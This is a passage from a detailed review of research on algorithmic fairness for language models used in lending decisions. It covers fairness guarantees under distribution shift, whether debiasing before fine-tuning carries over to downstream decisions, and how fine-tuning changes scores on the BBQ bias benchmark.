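The practical importance of the impossibility results is less clear. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites work by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets, which found that these results often overstate the practical trade-off. This is compatible with the theorems, since criteria that cannot all hold exactly may still hold within a tolerance of 0.05. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions the assumption that decisions do not affect base rates. If people change their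 behaviour in response to a classifier, a suitable policy could equalise the base rates and remove the conflict. However, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist can certify fairness, so meeting a few compatible criteria is not enough to establish it.

### Which shifts preserve a guarantee

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give a causal account. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects among the protected attribute, the features and the outcome. They then add a variable for the domain, with an arrow to everything that it changes directly. Conditions for transfer follow from the graph. The gap in approval rates stays the same if, within each group, the model's inputs have the same distribution in both domains. The gaps in error rates stay the same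 if this holds among people of the same group and the same outcome. Applied to lending, the conditions give the following:

| What differs in the new domain | SPD | EOD and AOD | Data needed to re-estimate all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Preserved | Preserved | None |
| Base rates, while people of the same group and outcome keep the same features | Can change | Preserved | Features and groups of new applicants |
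| Features within groups, while the same features still imply the same chance of repaying | Can change | Can change | Features and groups of new applicants |
| The chance of repaying, while features within groups stay the same | Preserved | Can change | Repayment outcomes as well |
| Several of these at once | Can change | Can change | Repayment outcomes as well |

The first row assumes that the groups whose sizes change are the ones the bank compares. If the bank compares women with men and the women in the new region are older, the gap between the sexes may change. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a method by Giguere and colleagues for shifts in demographic proportions. The user must know the new proportions exactly or within limits. The method trains a model on one part of the data, then uses the rest to calculate how unfair the model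 could be under the new proportions. If it cannot guarantee fairness with high confidence, it returns no model.

Schrouff and colleagues test which row applies by taking a sample from each domain and reweighting the samples so that a variable's causes match. If the variable still differs, the domain affects it directly. A small sample can miss a real difference, so finding none does not prove that a guarantee holds. In both of their medical applications, several things had changed at once. Correcting the model on its original data offers a provable benefit mostly when only the demographic mix changes. They tried this in one of the applications, and it did not help in the new domain.

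*Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Mhasawade and colleagues, 2019) uses a causal graph to select only features that keep both accuracy and fairness stable. Schrouff and colleagues point out that this method cannot handle a direct change in the outcome, and that it would have left no features to use in their hospital records.

A bank that cannot rule out a change in its data may still be able to calculate how much its approval gap could grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) derive this worst case in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. When only base rates change, SPD can grow by at most each group's change in base rate times |TPR − FPR|, summed over the two groups. If each base rate in the lending example changes by up to 0.1, SPD grows by at most 0.14. A more accurate model has a larger TPR − FPR, so its approval gap can grow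 more under the same change.

When the features move instead, let ω be the factor by which a given type of applicant becomes more or less common, and β a group's old approval rate. SPD can then grow by at most the sum over the groups of

√( β (1 − β) × variance of ω )

If approval rates are 0.5 and the frequency of each type typically changes by 20% (a variance of 0.04), each group contributes 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. This limit is too loose to guarantee a tolerance of 0.05, although the actual change may be much smaller.

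Chen, Raab and colleagues compared these limits with about 1.6 million US census survey records, using models that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Some features were much more likely than the outcome to differ between states, but within states the outcome was more likely to change between 2014 and 2018. A model used in a new place may therefore need different checks from one kept for four years. The limits on SPD were useful for only some thresholds when models moved between states. Over time, they overestimated the change, but by less than a factor of ten.

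### Removing bias once for every use

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee equal approval rates in every population. If a decision rule approves someone in one group and rejects someone in the other, a population made up only of people like these two has an SPD of 1. This limits what developers can achieve by removing bias from a model's internal representation once and letting everyone build on the result, as many would like to do.

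No real branch has such applicants, so this shows that an unconditional guarantee is impossible but not how often debiasing fails. Their result on error rates is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the population to change. If two different tasks involve the same people and at least one task has unequal base rates, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks while ensuring equal error rates for every classifier built on it.

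*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) appears to contradict this, because its method limits SPD for all downstream models and tasks at a chosen confidence level. But the guarantee assumes that features and protected attributes keep their distribution, and it does not cover error rates. Under those conditions, SPD doesn't depend on the task. Both papers also assume that the representation stays fixed. Full fine-tuning and LoRA can change a language model's internal vectors, so information the developer removed upstream may return.

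### What carries over to a model that writes text

The approval-rate formula and Chouldechova's identity depend only on counts of decisions, so they hold for any language model whose answers the bank can read as yes or no. The results of Chen, Raab and colleagues also cover models that decide partly at random, as a language model does at a temperature above zero. Group-specific thresholds and the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues require a score. The probability the model assigns to "approve" as its next word could serve as one, if the vendor reveals it.

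The assumption about features is harder to satisfy with text, because the features include everything in the prompt. If staff at a new branch write longer notes, the model's input changes even for qualified applicants with the same finances, and the guarantee for EOD no longer holds. Using a fixed template to turn each record into text avoids much of this problem.

Less of the theory applies outside yes-or-no decisions. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that when the outcome is a quantity, such as an amount of money, the impossibility result needs extra assumptions about how group membership and predictions vary with it. An essay or a conversation may have no correct outcome to compare the model's output with. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose model cannot be fair across all its uses, because it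 has no single target population and different uses call for different treatment of the same attribute. For example, a model may need to ignore sex in lending but consider it in medicine. Their argument is conceptual rather than mathematical. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which a bank with one use and a defined set of applicants can still do.

All the results on shifts keep the model fixed while the population changes, whereas fine-tuning changes the model. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, study fine-tuning with a reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. The training favours high-scoring answers but penalises distance from the original model, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. They state that, on the same distribution of prompts,

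gap after tuning ≤ gap before tuning + √( 2 × KL )

A gap cannot exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative once KL reaches 0.5. The limit can also fail when the groups differ in size. Suppose the original model approves half of each group, and tuning raises approval to 80% in a group that makes up a tenth of the prompts while leaving the other group unchanged. The average KL is only about 0.019, which gives a limit of 0.20, but the gap has grown to 0.30. The limit fails because the proof bounds changes over all prompts together, and a large change in a small group barely affects the average KL.

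Choi and colleagues also state that tuning a model with a fairness-constrained reward model makes it at least as fair, up to a small error term, as tuning it with an unconstrained one. This result compares two ways of tuning on the same prompts, so it does not guarantee that the tuned model's fairness gap will be small, and it does not cover a new domain. Their main benchmark tests used the reward model directly to choose among answers, so they are weak evidence about a model tuned with it.

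*COFT* (2026) does address new prompts. Its method changes how a model chooses words while reasoning, and is calibrated on sample prompts to reach a target coverage, the share of cases in which the calibration holds. If no kind of prompt becomes more than ρ times as common as it was in the sample, a target of 90% guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 0.1ρ. On Llama 2 13B, a change of topic with an estimated ρ of 1.4 lowered coverage from 0.91 to 0.87, just above the guaranteed 0.86. The guarantee applies only to coverage, not to SPD, which rose from 0.06 to 0.08. Guaranteed coverage falls to zero at ρ = 10, and ρ has no upper limit if the new domain includes kinds of prompts that the sample lacked.

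## Experiments that reduce bias before a model is adapted

Lechner and colleagues ruled out a universal guarantee, but reducing bias in a model before its release might still help most of the organisations that build on it. Suppose the bank can choose between an ordinary language model and one whose developer has weakened its association between women and unpaid loans. The bank will fine-tune either model on its own records without further mitigation. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether the second model would make fairer decisions.

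They call this approach upstream bias mitigation. It is attractive because the bank needs neither a special training objective nor a record of its customers' sex or race. The approach depends on the bias transfer hypothesis, which Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. The hypothesis is that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training, its first and most general stage of training, carry over into harmful behaviour on a task after fine-tuning. If they don't carry over, removing them upstream won't make the bank's decisions fairer.

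### Debias, replace the classifier, fine-tune again

The early experiments used encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which have roughly 100 to 350 million parameters. An encoder turns a text into vectors instead of writing a reply, and engineers add a small classifier layer on top to make the decision. The method of Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, relies on this division:

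1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on an upstream task, such as detecting hate speech on one website, while applying a mitigation method.
2. Discard the classifier layer and keep the encoder.
3. Attach a new classifier layer with fresh starting values.
4. Fine-tune the encoder and the new layer together on another data set or task, for accuracy alone.

The experiments tested two mitigation methods in the first step, explanation regularisation and adversarial debiasing. Explanation regularisation measures how much the model's prediction changes when a group word such as "Muslim" is removed from the sentence, and adds the square of that change to the training loss. Adversarial debiasing was applied to the encoder's vectors instead of the model's predictions.

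The study covered six data sets and three kinds of bias: false positives on harmless sentences that name a group, false positives on African American English, and gender stereotypes about occupations. The table gives results for using explanation regularisation to reduce the first kind. The data come from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Each score is the sum, over all group names, of the absolute difference between the false-positive rate for sentences containing that name and the overall false-positive rate, so 0 is ideal.

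| Training | One half of Gab, then the other | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final data set only | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both, no mitigation | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both, mitigation upstream | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final data set only, with mitigation | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Upstream mitigation beat ordinary fine-tuning in all three columns, and Jin and colleagues concluded that its effects transfer. But in the second row, training on an extra hate-speech data set lowered the score even without mitigation. When the domain changed from Stormfront to Gab, this extra training accounted for 6.0 of the 7.8 points of improvement. The remaining 1.8 points are smaller than the reported spread of ±3.3 in the debiased model's score. The mitigation itself clearly mattered only in the first column, where the domain stayed the same. Mitigating directly on the final data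 set worked much better in all three columns.

The method did better on a second test, which used 25,000 harmless sentences from the New York Times, each naming a group. After the change from Gab to Stormfront, the debiased model correctly classified 81% of them as harmless, compared with 77% for the model with the same extra training and no mitigation. After the change from Stormfront to Gab, the figures were 75% and 67%, though the unmitigated model's result varied widely between runs.

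For dialect, upstream mitigation even worked better than direct mitigation. After ordinary fine-tuning, a classifier labeled 78.8% of the tweets in a large African American English collection as harmless, and presumably nearly all of them were. Adversarial debiasing on the final data set lowered this share to 77.5%, while the same method applied upstream, on a different set of tweets, raised it to 81.2%.

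Debiasing transferred less well when the task changed. The researchers debiased a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, then fine-tuned it to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with no upstream training on occupations, 10.5 with undebiased upstream training and 9.3 with debiased upstream training. Debiasing removed about half of the increase caused by upstream training, so skipping both steps would have left a smaller gap.

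Debiasing for several attributes at once gave unstable results. A model debiased for group names on Gab and for dialect on tweets showed less of both biases downstream. When Stormfront replaced Gab as the upstream source, one variant scored 21.3 for group names, slightly worse than the 20.0 of a model with no upstream training.

Jin and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why debiasing can survive further training. Fine-tuning changes parameters in proportion to gradients, which measure how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes slightly. In the debiased encoder, the importance of group names and the gradient of that importance were both small, so early fine-tuning steps hardly changed that importance.

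Freezing the encoder protected the debiasing better from Stormfront to Gab, cutting the score from 12.2 to 7.8, though it also lowered accuracy somewhat. But from Gab to Stormfront, freezing reduced the share of harmless news sentences passed from 81% to 65%, and it also reduced the share of tweets passed in the dialect test. The researchers suspect that a classifier on a frozen encoder has too little flexibility and so relies on crude cues. The result doesn't apply directly to LoRA, which still changes what every adapted layer computes.

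### Bias from two sources

Steed and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by changing RoBERTa's upstream bias in several ways and measuring the effects after fine-tuning. In one task, the model predicted which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies without pronouns. In the other, it detected toxic remarks among about 130,000 Wikipedia discussion comments, with attention to 50 terms for social groups.

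For occupations, the upstream measure was how readily the model fills in "she" compared with "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", adjusted for how common each pronoun is. The downstream measure was the true-positive rate for biographies with she/her pronouns divided by the rate for those with he/him, which is the ratio version of the gap that EOD measures. For toxicity, the upstream measure was how negative the model's completions were for phrases like "a gay person is", and the downstream measure was false alarms.

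Before fine-tuning, the researchers added random noise to the model's word vectors, applied a projection method called Sent-debias at up to 50 times the normal strength, and replaced the pre-trained parameters with random ones. These changes hardly affected downstream bias in the occupation task. At every strength of Sent-debias, the classifier recognised surgeons with he/him pronouns about 1.3 times as often as those with she/her. Even the model with random parameters, which had inherited no stereotypes from pre-training, developed nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93.

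To separate the influence of the pre-trained model from that of the fine-tuning data, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments for template and model

The share is the proportion of biographies in each occupation that use she/her. If upstream bias drove the gaps, β₁ should be positive and larger than β₂. Across all pre-trained versions, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share went with a 6.5% higher ratio, while the largest upstream mitigation went with a change of only 0.5%. For the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias, and adding the share raised this to 50%.

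The toxicity results are less one-sided. A difference of one standard deviation in upstream bias between groups was associated with a 3.7% higher false-positive rate, and a 10-point rise in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. The fine-tuning data again had the larger effect. But for the unmodified model, controlling for the data barely changed the coefficient on upstream bias, from 0.569 to 0.568. The data therefore improved the prediction but didn't explain the link between upstream bias and false positives.

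Another toxicity experiment shows that pre-training still matters. The researchers removed comments that mention the group terms from the fine-tuning data, for models with and without pre-training. The table shows how strongly each model's pattern of false alarms correlates with the ordinary model's.

| | Pre-trained | Not pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with group terms kept | 1.00 (the ordinary model) | 0.64 |
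| All such comments removed | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when both sources were gone. The pre-trained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, which Steed and colleagues suspect it had learned from abusive uses of the word on the web. The models without pre-training were much less accurate (67% against 94% with the full data), so the comparison is rough. Still, the table suggests that biased fine-tuning data can produce much of the same pattern on its own, which would explain why upstream mitigation can appear useless even when upstream bias is real.

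A correlation measures whether the pattern of gaps stayed the same, but not whether the gaps shrank. If an intervention halved every gap, the correlation with the original gaps would still be 1. The surgeon figures are therefore better evidence against Sent-debias than its correlation of 0.96. In the slides for their talk, Steed and colleagues recommend debiasing both upstream and downstream rather than doing only one, but they prefer careful selection of data at both stages to debiasing at both.

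They also consider their results broadly consistent with Jin's. Jin's method fine-tunes the whole encoder on a related task with labelled examples, whereas Sent-debias only subtracts a direction from vectors. The two studies' findings on whether fine-tuning can reduce bias therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

### What to change in the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues tried balancing the fine-tuning data by sampling biographies so that each occupation had equal numbers with she/her and he/him pronouns. The pattern of gaps hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94. They concluded that simple changes to how often words or labels appear together do not work on a pre-trained model.

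*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, repeated much of Steed's design with BERT on the same two tasks and again found that upstream changes did little. Rebalancing to equal numbers of each pronoun left the bias almost unchanged, as in Steed's study. The abstract states that even slight changes to co-occurrence rates have a significant effect after pre-training, which overstates the disagreement with Steed.

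Baksi and colleagues added an edit that removes gendered words from the biographies. They searched BERT's vocabulary for words whose vectors lie close to "he" or "she", checked the results by hand and deleted the top 75. Downstream bias then fell for every occupation in the pre-trained model. Rebalancing changes how many women appear among the surgeons, but it leaves words such as "mother" in their biographies, and the model can use those words to apply what it learned in pre-training. Deleting the words prevents this.

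They also devised a way to find such words using a gender direction in an older set of word vectors. By averaging the scores of all the words in a biography, they identified the pronoun group with 96% accuracy without gender labels. This method could help a lender that has no record of its customers' sex, but it also shows how much information about a person's sex ordinary text contains.

### When the metric improves and the bias remains

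Some of the conflict comes from how studies measure bias. Upstream studies usually measure intrinsic bias, such as word associations, and then look for a change in extrinsic bias, such as unequal error rates. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), cited by Steed and colleagues, found no reliable correlation between the two for older word vectors. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) tested for a correlation in 19 language models because earlier studies had contradicted each other.

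Intrinsic metrics can also contradict one another. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) applied three debiasing methods to large versions of BERT and ALBERT, a smaller relative. They measured bias with one metric that compares distances between vectors and another that compares word probabilities. On BERT, Context-debias greatly improved the first metric and worsened the second, while Sent-debias did the reverse. A developer could report success with either method by choosing the metric that favors it.

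Tokpo and colleagues then tested whether debiasing had removed the gender information. They trained a simple classifier to tell the vectors of explicitly female words, such as "woman", from those of explicitly male words. They gave it the vectors of stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences with no gendered words. If the information had been removed, the classifier should have done no better than guessing. For ALBERT with Sent-debias, the classifier was almost as accurate as for the original model, though less confident.

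A gender classifier's low confidence is little protection against bias after fine-tuning. Suppose the classifier gives "nurse" and every other stereotypically female word a 51% probability of being female, and every stereotypically male word 49%. The average bias is only one percentage point from neutral, yet the classifier sorts every word correctly. Fine-tuning can multiply that difference by a large weight if doing so helps predict the labels in biased data.

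None of the three methods significantly narrowed the gap in true-positive rates on its own. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data did, which agrees with Baksi and colleagues. Swapping gendered words in both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data produced the narrowest gap, as one would expect if both are sources of bias. Whether upstream mitigation transferred also depended on the downstream metric, since Sent-debias did improve the results of a counterfactual test that swapped the gendered words in each biography. Sent-debias removes gender from the vector for the whole text, so it acts directly on the information the classifier receives.

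Tokpo and colleagues also criticise Steed's choice of upstream metric. Sent-debias changes the model's final vectors without altering its inner layers, where the association between occupation and gender arises, so a test based on predicting pronouns may exaggerate how much Steed's experiments with Sent-debias reduced upstream bias. But this objection doesn't affect the experiment with random parameters, and Sent-debias still had the lowest bias when Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test to predict the stereotyped words instead.

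### Generative models adapted by prompting

These results are now mostly of historical interest to a bank choosing a model, because the encoders were small and researchers fully fine-tuned them, whereas many organisations now only prompt a generative model. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) warn against concluding from the encoder studies that bias in the original model is unimportant. They attribute the missing correlation in the study of 19 models to mismatched metrics and noisy data, so they used the same metric before and after adaptation.

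Their main test has 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, the pronoun could grammatically refer to either person. The metric, selection bias, is the rate at which the model chooses an occupation when the pronoun is "he" minus the rate when it is "she". If a model picks the carpenter 70% of the time for "he" and 30% for "she", its selection bias for carpenters is 40 percentage points. The researchers first measured this from the probabilities the model gives to each continuation of a sentence, then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt, with or without solved examples.

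Across 40 occupations, the correlation between a model's original bias and its bias under a prompt was at least 0.94 in all four models (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B). With chain-of-thought prompting, it was at least 0.97. On a separate set of questions about other attributes, the lowest correlations were 0.99 for socio-economic status, 0.98 for age, 0.79 for physical appearance, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality. Original bias therefore poorly predicts bias under a prompt for sexual orientation and nationality.

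Sivakumar and colleagues state that they show correlation and make no claim about causes. They did not debias a model and then prompt it, so their results can't show that debiasing would have helped. A high correlation is less surprising here than it would be after fine-tuning, because the parameters stay the same and both measurements test the same model on the same sentences. Using one metric avoids the problem of mismatched metrics, but it also makes the upstream and downstream tests very similar. The task of choosing between a carpenter and a cashier is also very different from approving a loan.

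The correlations are also a poor measure of the amount of bias. In Llama 3 70B, average selection bias fell from 22.0 to 9.9 points when the researchers prompted the model without examples, while the correlation was 0.94. The bias for each occupation was generally in the same direction, but on average less than half as large. Results were similar for Llama 3 8B when the researchers put up to 100 solved cases in the prompt. When those cases contradicted stereotypes and included more of the occupations with the worst bias, average bias fell from 27.8 to 15.1 points, while the correlation remained at 0.91.

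They also tested prompts meant to stop the transfer. On Llama 3 8B, asking the model to explain possible stereotypes or to reconsider its answer raised the bias slightly, to between 28 and 30 points. Two other approaches lowered it. The first has the model answer with neutral placeholders before it sees the original words. This cut the average bias to 5.7 points but reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 90.3%. The second begins the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men. The table shows the correlation with the original bias that remained in each model.

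| Model | Neutral placeholders | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | −0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.95 | −0.56 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Neither approach worked on all four models. Placeholders substantially weakened the correlation in only one. Reversed stereotypes had almost no effect on Falcon's pattern and nearly inverted Llama 3 70B's, which is no fairer to the applicants who now face the opposite prejudice. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning respond better to such prompts. But placeholders worked better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama than on the 70-billion one, which scored much higher on their reasoning test. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the suggestion needs testing on stronger ones.

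### Debiasing generative models before fine-tuning

Answering the bank's original question requires debiasing a generative model and then fine-tuning it for decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues come close to this in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025, revised 2026). They debiased versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, then used them for decisions about credit, employment and income. In some tests they fine-tuned the model as a classifier, and in others they fed its vectors to a separate classifier.

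The method starts from questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Suppose the model gives "women" a probability of 0.03 as the next word and "men" 0.01. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, a gap of 0.5. Only suppressing "women" could reverse the bias, so the training combines four aims: make the stereotypical answer less likely, make the other answer more likely, penalise the squared difference between them, and stay close to the original model on neutral prompts.

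Arzaghi and colleagues report that this significantly reduced intrinsic gender bias and improved downstream fairness in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. They measured fairness with demographic parity and equalised odds, the criteria behind SPD and AOD, and with differences in accuracy. They chose the final version of each model by accuracy alone, as a bank might, so the improvement did not come from picking the version that looked fairest. Adding mitigation downstream, by swapping gendered terms in the data or prompting the model to correct itself, improved fairness further.

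This is better evidence for upstream mitigation than any correlation, because the researchers changed the upstream bias directly. It contradicts the strong reading of Steed's results, that upstream changes mostly don't help. But the researchers studied only gender, which they treated as binary, and the improvement did not appear in every setting. The credit data set also has only 1,000 records, so differences between groups there are hard to measure precisely.

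*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) uses a related method and reports that its debiasing transfers across variants of a model. It concludes that pre-training entrenches bias, which then persists through fine-tuning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how bias develops, supports part of this conclusion. It examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, stereotypical preferences rose most sharply during the first 7% of pre-training, as the model acquired basic language skills. They then stayed broadly stable, even through the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions.

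Sivakumar and colleagues found the same stability between two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Selection bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon, with correlations of at least 0.98.

Yahia and colleagues show that ordinary later training leaves stereotypes in place, and they infer that effective debiasing has to take place during pre-training. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because it is compatible with Arzaghi's finding that later training designed to remove stereotypes can work. They also measured preferences between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and Tokpo's results show how poorly such measures can predict decisions.

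Intervening in pre-training also has unpredictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 mixtures of training data. Removing Reddit from one mixture reduced gender bias on both benchmarks, but race bias rose on one and fell on the other. When they kept only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest, the overall bias score on one benchmark rose by 3.7 percentage points for one collection of text and fell by 1.9 for another. A developer therefore can't assume that a data filter that reduced bias in one model will reduce it in the next.

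An internal measure of bias can sometimes track a generative model's behaviour. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), shifts in the models' internal vectors tracked changes in an external bias score after full fine-tuning in three model families. The relationship was noisier with LoRA, and for Gemma the correlation was near zero (−0.04). A bank that uses LoRA would therefore have particular reason to test the model's decisions directly.

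### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most of the findings are compatible if bias can enter from both the original model and the fine-tuning data. Prompting adds little or no new data, so the model's original pattern largely remains. Full fine-tuning on biased records can recreate bias that a developer has removed, and fine-tuning on clean records can leave the original bias in place. This would explain why combining upstream and downstream mitigation worked best in both Tokpo's and Arzaghi's studies. The explanation is still a hypothesis because these studies used different models, tasks and metrics.

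A direct test would need better controls than most of these experiments had. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) recommends always comparing the base model, the model fine-tuned on the original data and the model fine-tuned on debiased data, because fine-tuning alone can change bias. Jin's results show that a test also needs a model with the same upstream training but no mitigation. Without that control, most of the improvement from Stormfront to Gab would have looked like an effect of debiasing.

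For the bank's case, researchers could take three versions of one current generative model: the original, one with extra upstream training, and one with the same training plus mitigation. They would test each version with prompting alone and after LoRA or full fine-tuning on either the original loan records or an edited set. That makes 15 conditions, all judged by the same measures of lending decisions. Each would need several runs, because chance alone can change the results substantially. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten models that differed only in their random starting point, the scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

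If the debiased version did better under prompting and LoRA but not after full fine-tuning, then full fine-tuning probably overwrites the mitigation. If it did better only with the edited records, biased data would be the more likely reason the mitigation failed with the original records, and the bank would have to correct those records before it could benefit from the developer's work.

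## Experiments that measure fairness before and after fine-tuning

Organisations usually fine-tune a language model to improve its conversation or code, or to speed up loan assessments, rather than to change how fair it is. But this training can also change how the model answers questions about women, migrants or disabled people, because those answers depend on the same parameters as its other answers.

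Taraghi and colleagues ran the broadest test of this, using four open models. Their results depend heavily on how they measured fairness.

### The BBQ test

They used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *BBQ* (2021) introduced this hand-written set of questions about documented stereotypes in the English-speaking United States. It covers nine attributes, including age, disability, nationality and sexual orientation. Their version, BBQ-Lite, has 16,076 multiple-choice questions. They discarded 200, mostly because those questions compared two groups that both face stereotypes.

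In one item, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths lesson to speak to the teacher. The question is who is bad at maths, and the possible answers are the girl, the boy and "unknown". The ambiguous version gives no more information, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds that the girl found the lesson too easy while the boy was afraid of failing, so "the boy" is correct. Each version also has the opposite question, who is good at maths. A model that always picks the girl therefore gives one stereotyped answer and one that contradicts the stereotype.

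Besides accuracy, the benchmark has a bias score. For each type of context separately, let

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown") − 1

This is 1 if every such answer fits the stereotype, −1 if every one contradicts it and 0 if they split evenly. The two scores are then

bias in disambiguated contexts = s

bias in ambiguous contexts = (1 − accuracy) × s

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, giving 60 "unknown" answers, 30 that fit the stereotype and 10 that go against it. Its s is 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5 and its accuracy is 0.6, so its bias score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. This is the excess of stereotyped answers over anti-stereotyped ones, 20 out of 100. In disambiguated contexts, half of the correct answers fit the stereotype, so a model that answers every question correctly scores 0. For other models, the score is roughly accuracy when the facts fit the stereotype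 minus accuracy when they don't.

A model that picks the boy or the girl at random also gets a bias score of 0, even though it answers every ambiguous question wrong. The bias score is therefore only informative alongside accuracy.

Before fine-tuning, the four models differed mainly on the ambiguous questions.

| Original model | Ambiguous accuracy | Disambiguated accuracy | Ambiguous bias | Disambiguated bias |
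|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Dividing ambiguous bias by the error rate recovers s, which is between 0.3 and 0.4 for Llama, Mistral and Gemma. About two-thirds of each model's wrong answers therefore fitted the stereotype. Gemma has the highest bias score mostly because it guessed so often.

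### Fairness after ordinary fine-tuning

Taraghi and colleagues trained each model on about 20,800 examples from one of two popular general conversation datasets. They used LoRA, IA3, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, and varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the training objective. The objective was either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. They ran each setting three times, which produced 264 models. They dropped 10 that gave invalid output and 19 that could barely hold a conversation after fine-tuning, which left 235.

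Accuracy fell in both ambiguous and disambiguated contexts, but it fell more in ambiguous ones, by at least 13 percentage points in the worst-affected quarter of results. Bias grew in disambiguated contexts but showed no consistent change in ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions, the models typically guessed a person more often when they should have answered "unknown", without a matching increase in the surplus of stereotyped answers.

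The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the base model. Qwen showed no significant change on any fairness measure, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma lost accuracy in both contexts. In a quarter of the Llama results, ambiguous accuracy fell from 57% to 27% or lower. Llama had the highest disambiguated accuracy of the four before fine-tuning, so that score would have predicted poorly how well its fairness would last. Gemma was the only model whose ambiguous bias fell significantly, but it also became less accurate.

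Accuracy declined for nearly all nine attributes, most of all for sexual orientation and nationality, which had been among the fairest categories in the original models. The categories that started out fairest tended to lose most, which may be partly because a score of 90% can drop further than a score of 40%. The original models did worst on age and physical appearance, so a team that retested only those two would have missed the largest losses. For disability and for race and ethnicity, disambiguated accuracy fell and bias rose, so errors became both more common and more stereotyped.

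These comparisons ignore the sign of the bias score, so a change from +0.02 to −0.02 counts as no change. The researchers found 31 sign reversals in individual categories, 18 of them for sexual orientation, mostly where the score was already close to zero.

To test whether the conversation data was the cause, they fine-tuned 96 more models on CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises. Ambiguous accuracy again fell and disambiguated bias again rose, with few differences from matching models trained on conversation. Programming exercises contain little about social groups, so the models are unlikely to have learned new stereotypes from them. Perhaps training on either kind of data favors definite answers and so makes the model less likely to choose "unknown", but the study did not test this.

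DPO harmed fairness less than supervised fine-tuning did. Models trained with DPO did not differ significantly from the originals on any overall fairness measure, although Gemma could not be included for technical reasons. A lower learning rate also helped with ambiguous questions. The choice of conversation data and the number of training passes had no consistent effect.

### How LoRA, IA3 and learned prompts change a model

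The four methods act on different parts of the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every word. It compares one word's query with the other words' keys to calculate a weight for each of them, then uses those weights to combine their values. A feed-forward network then transforms the result.

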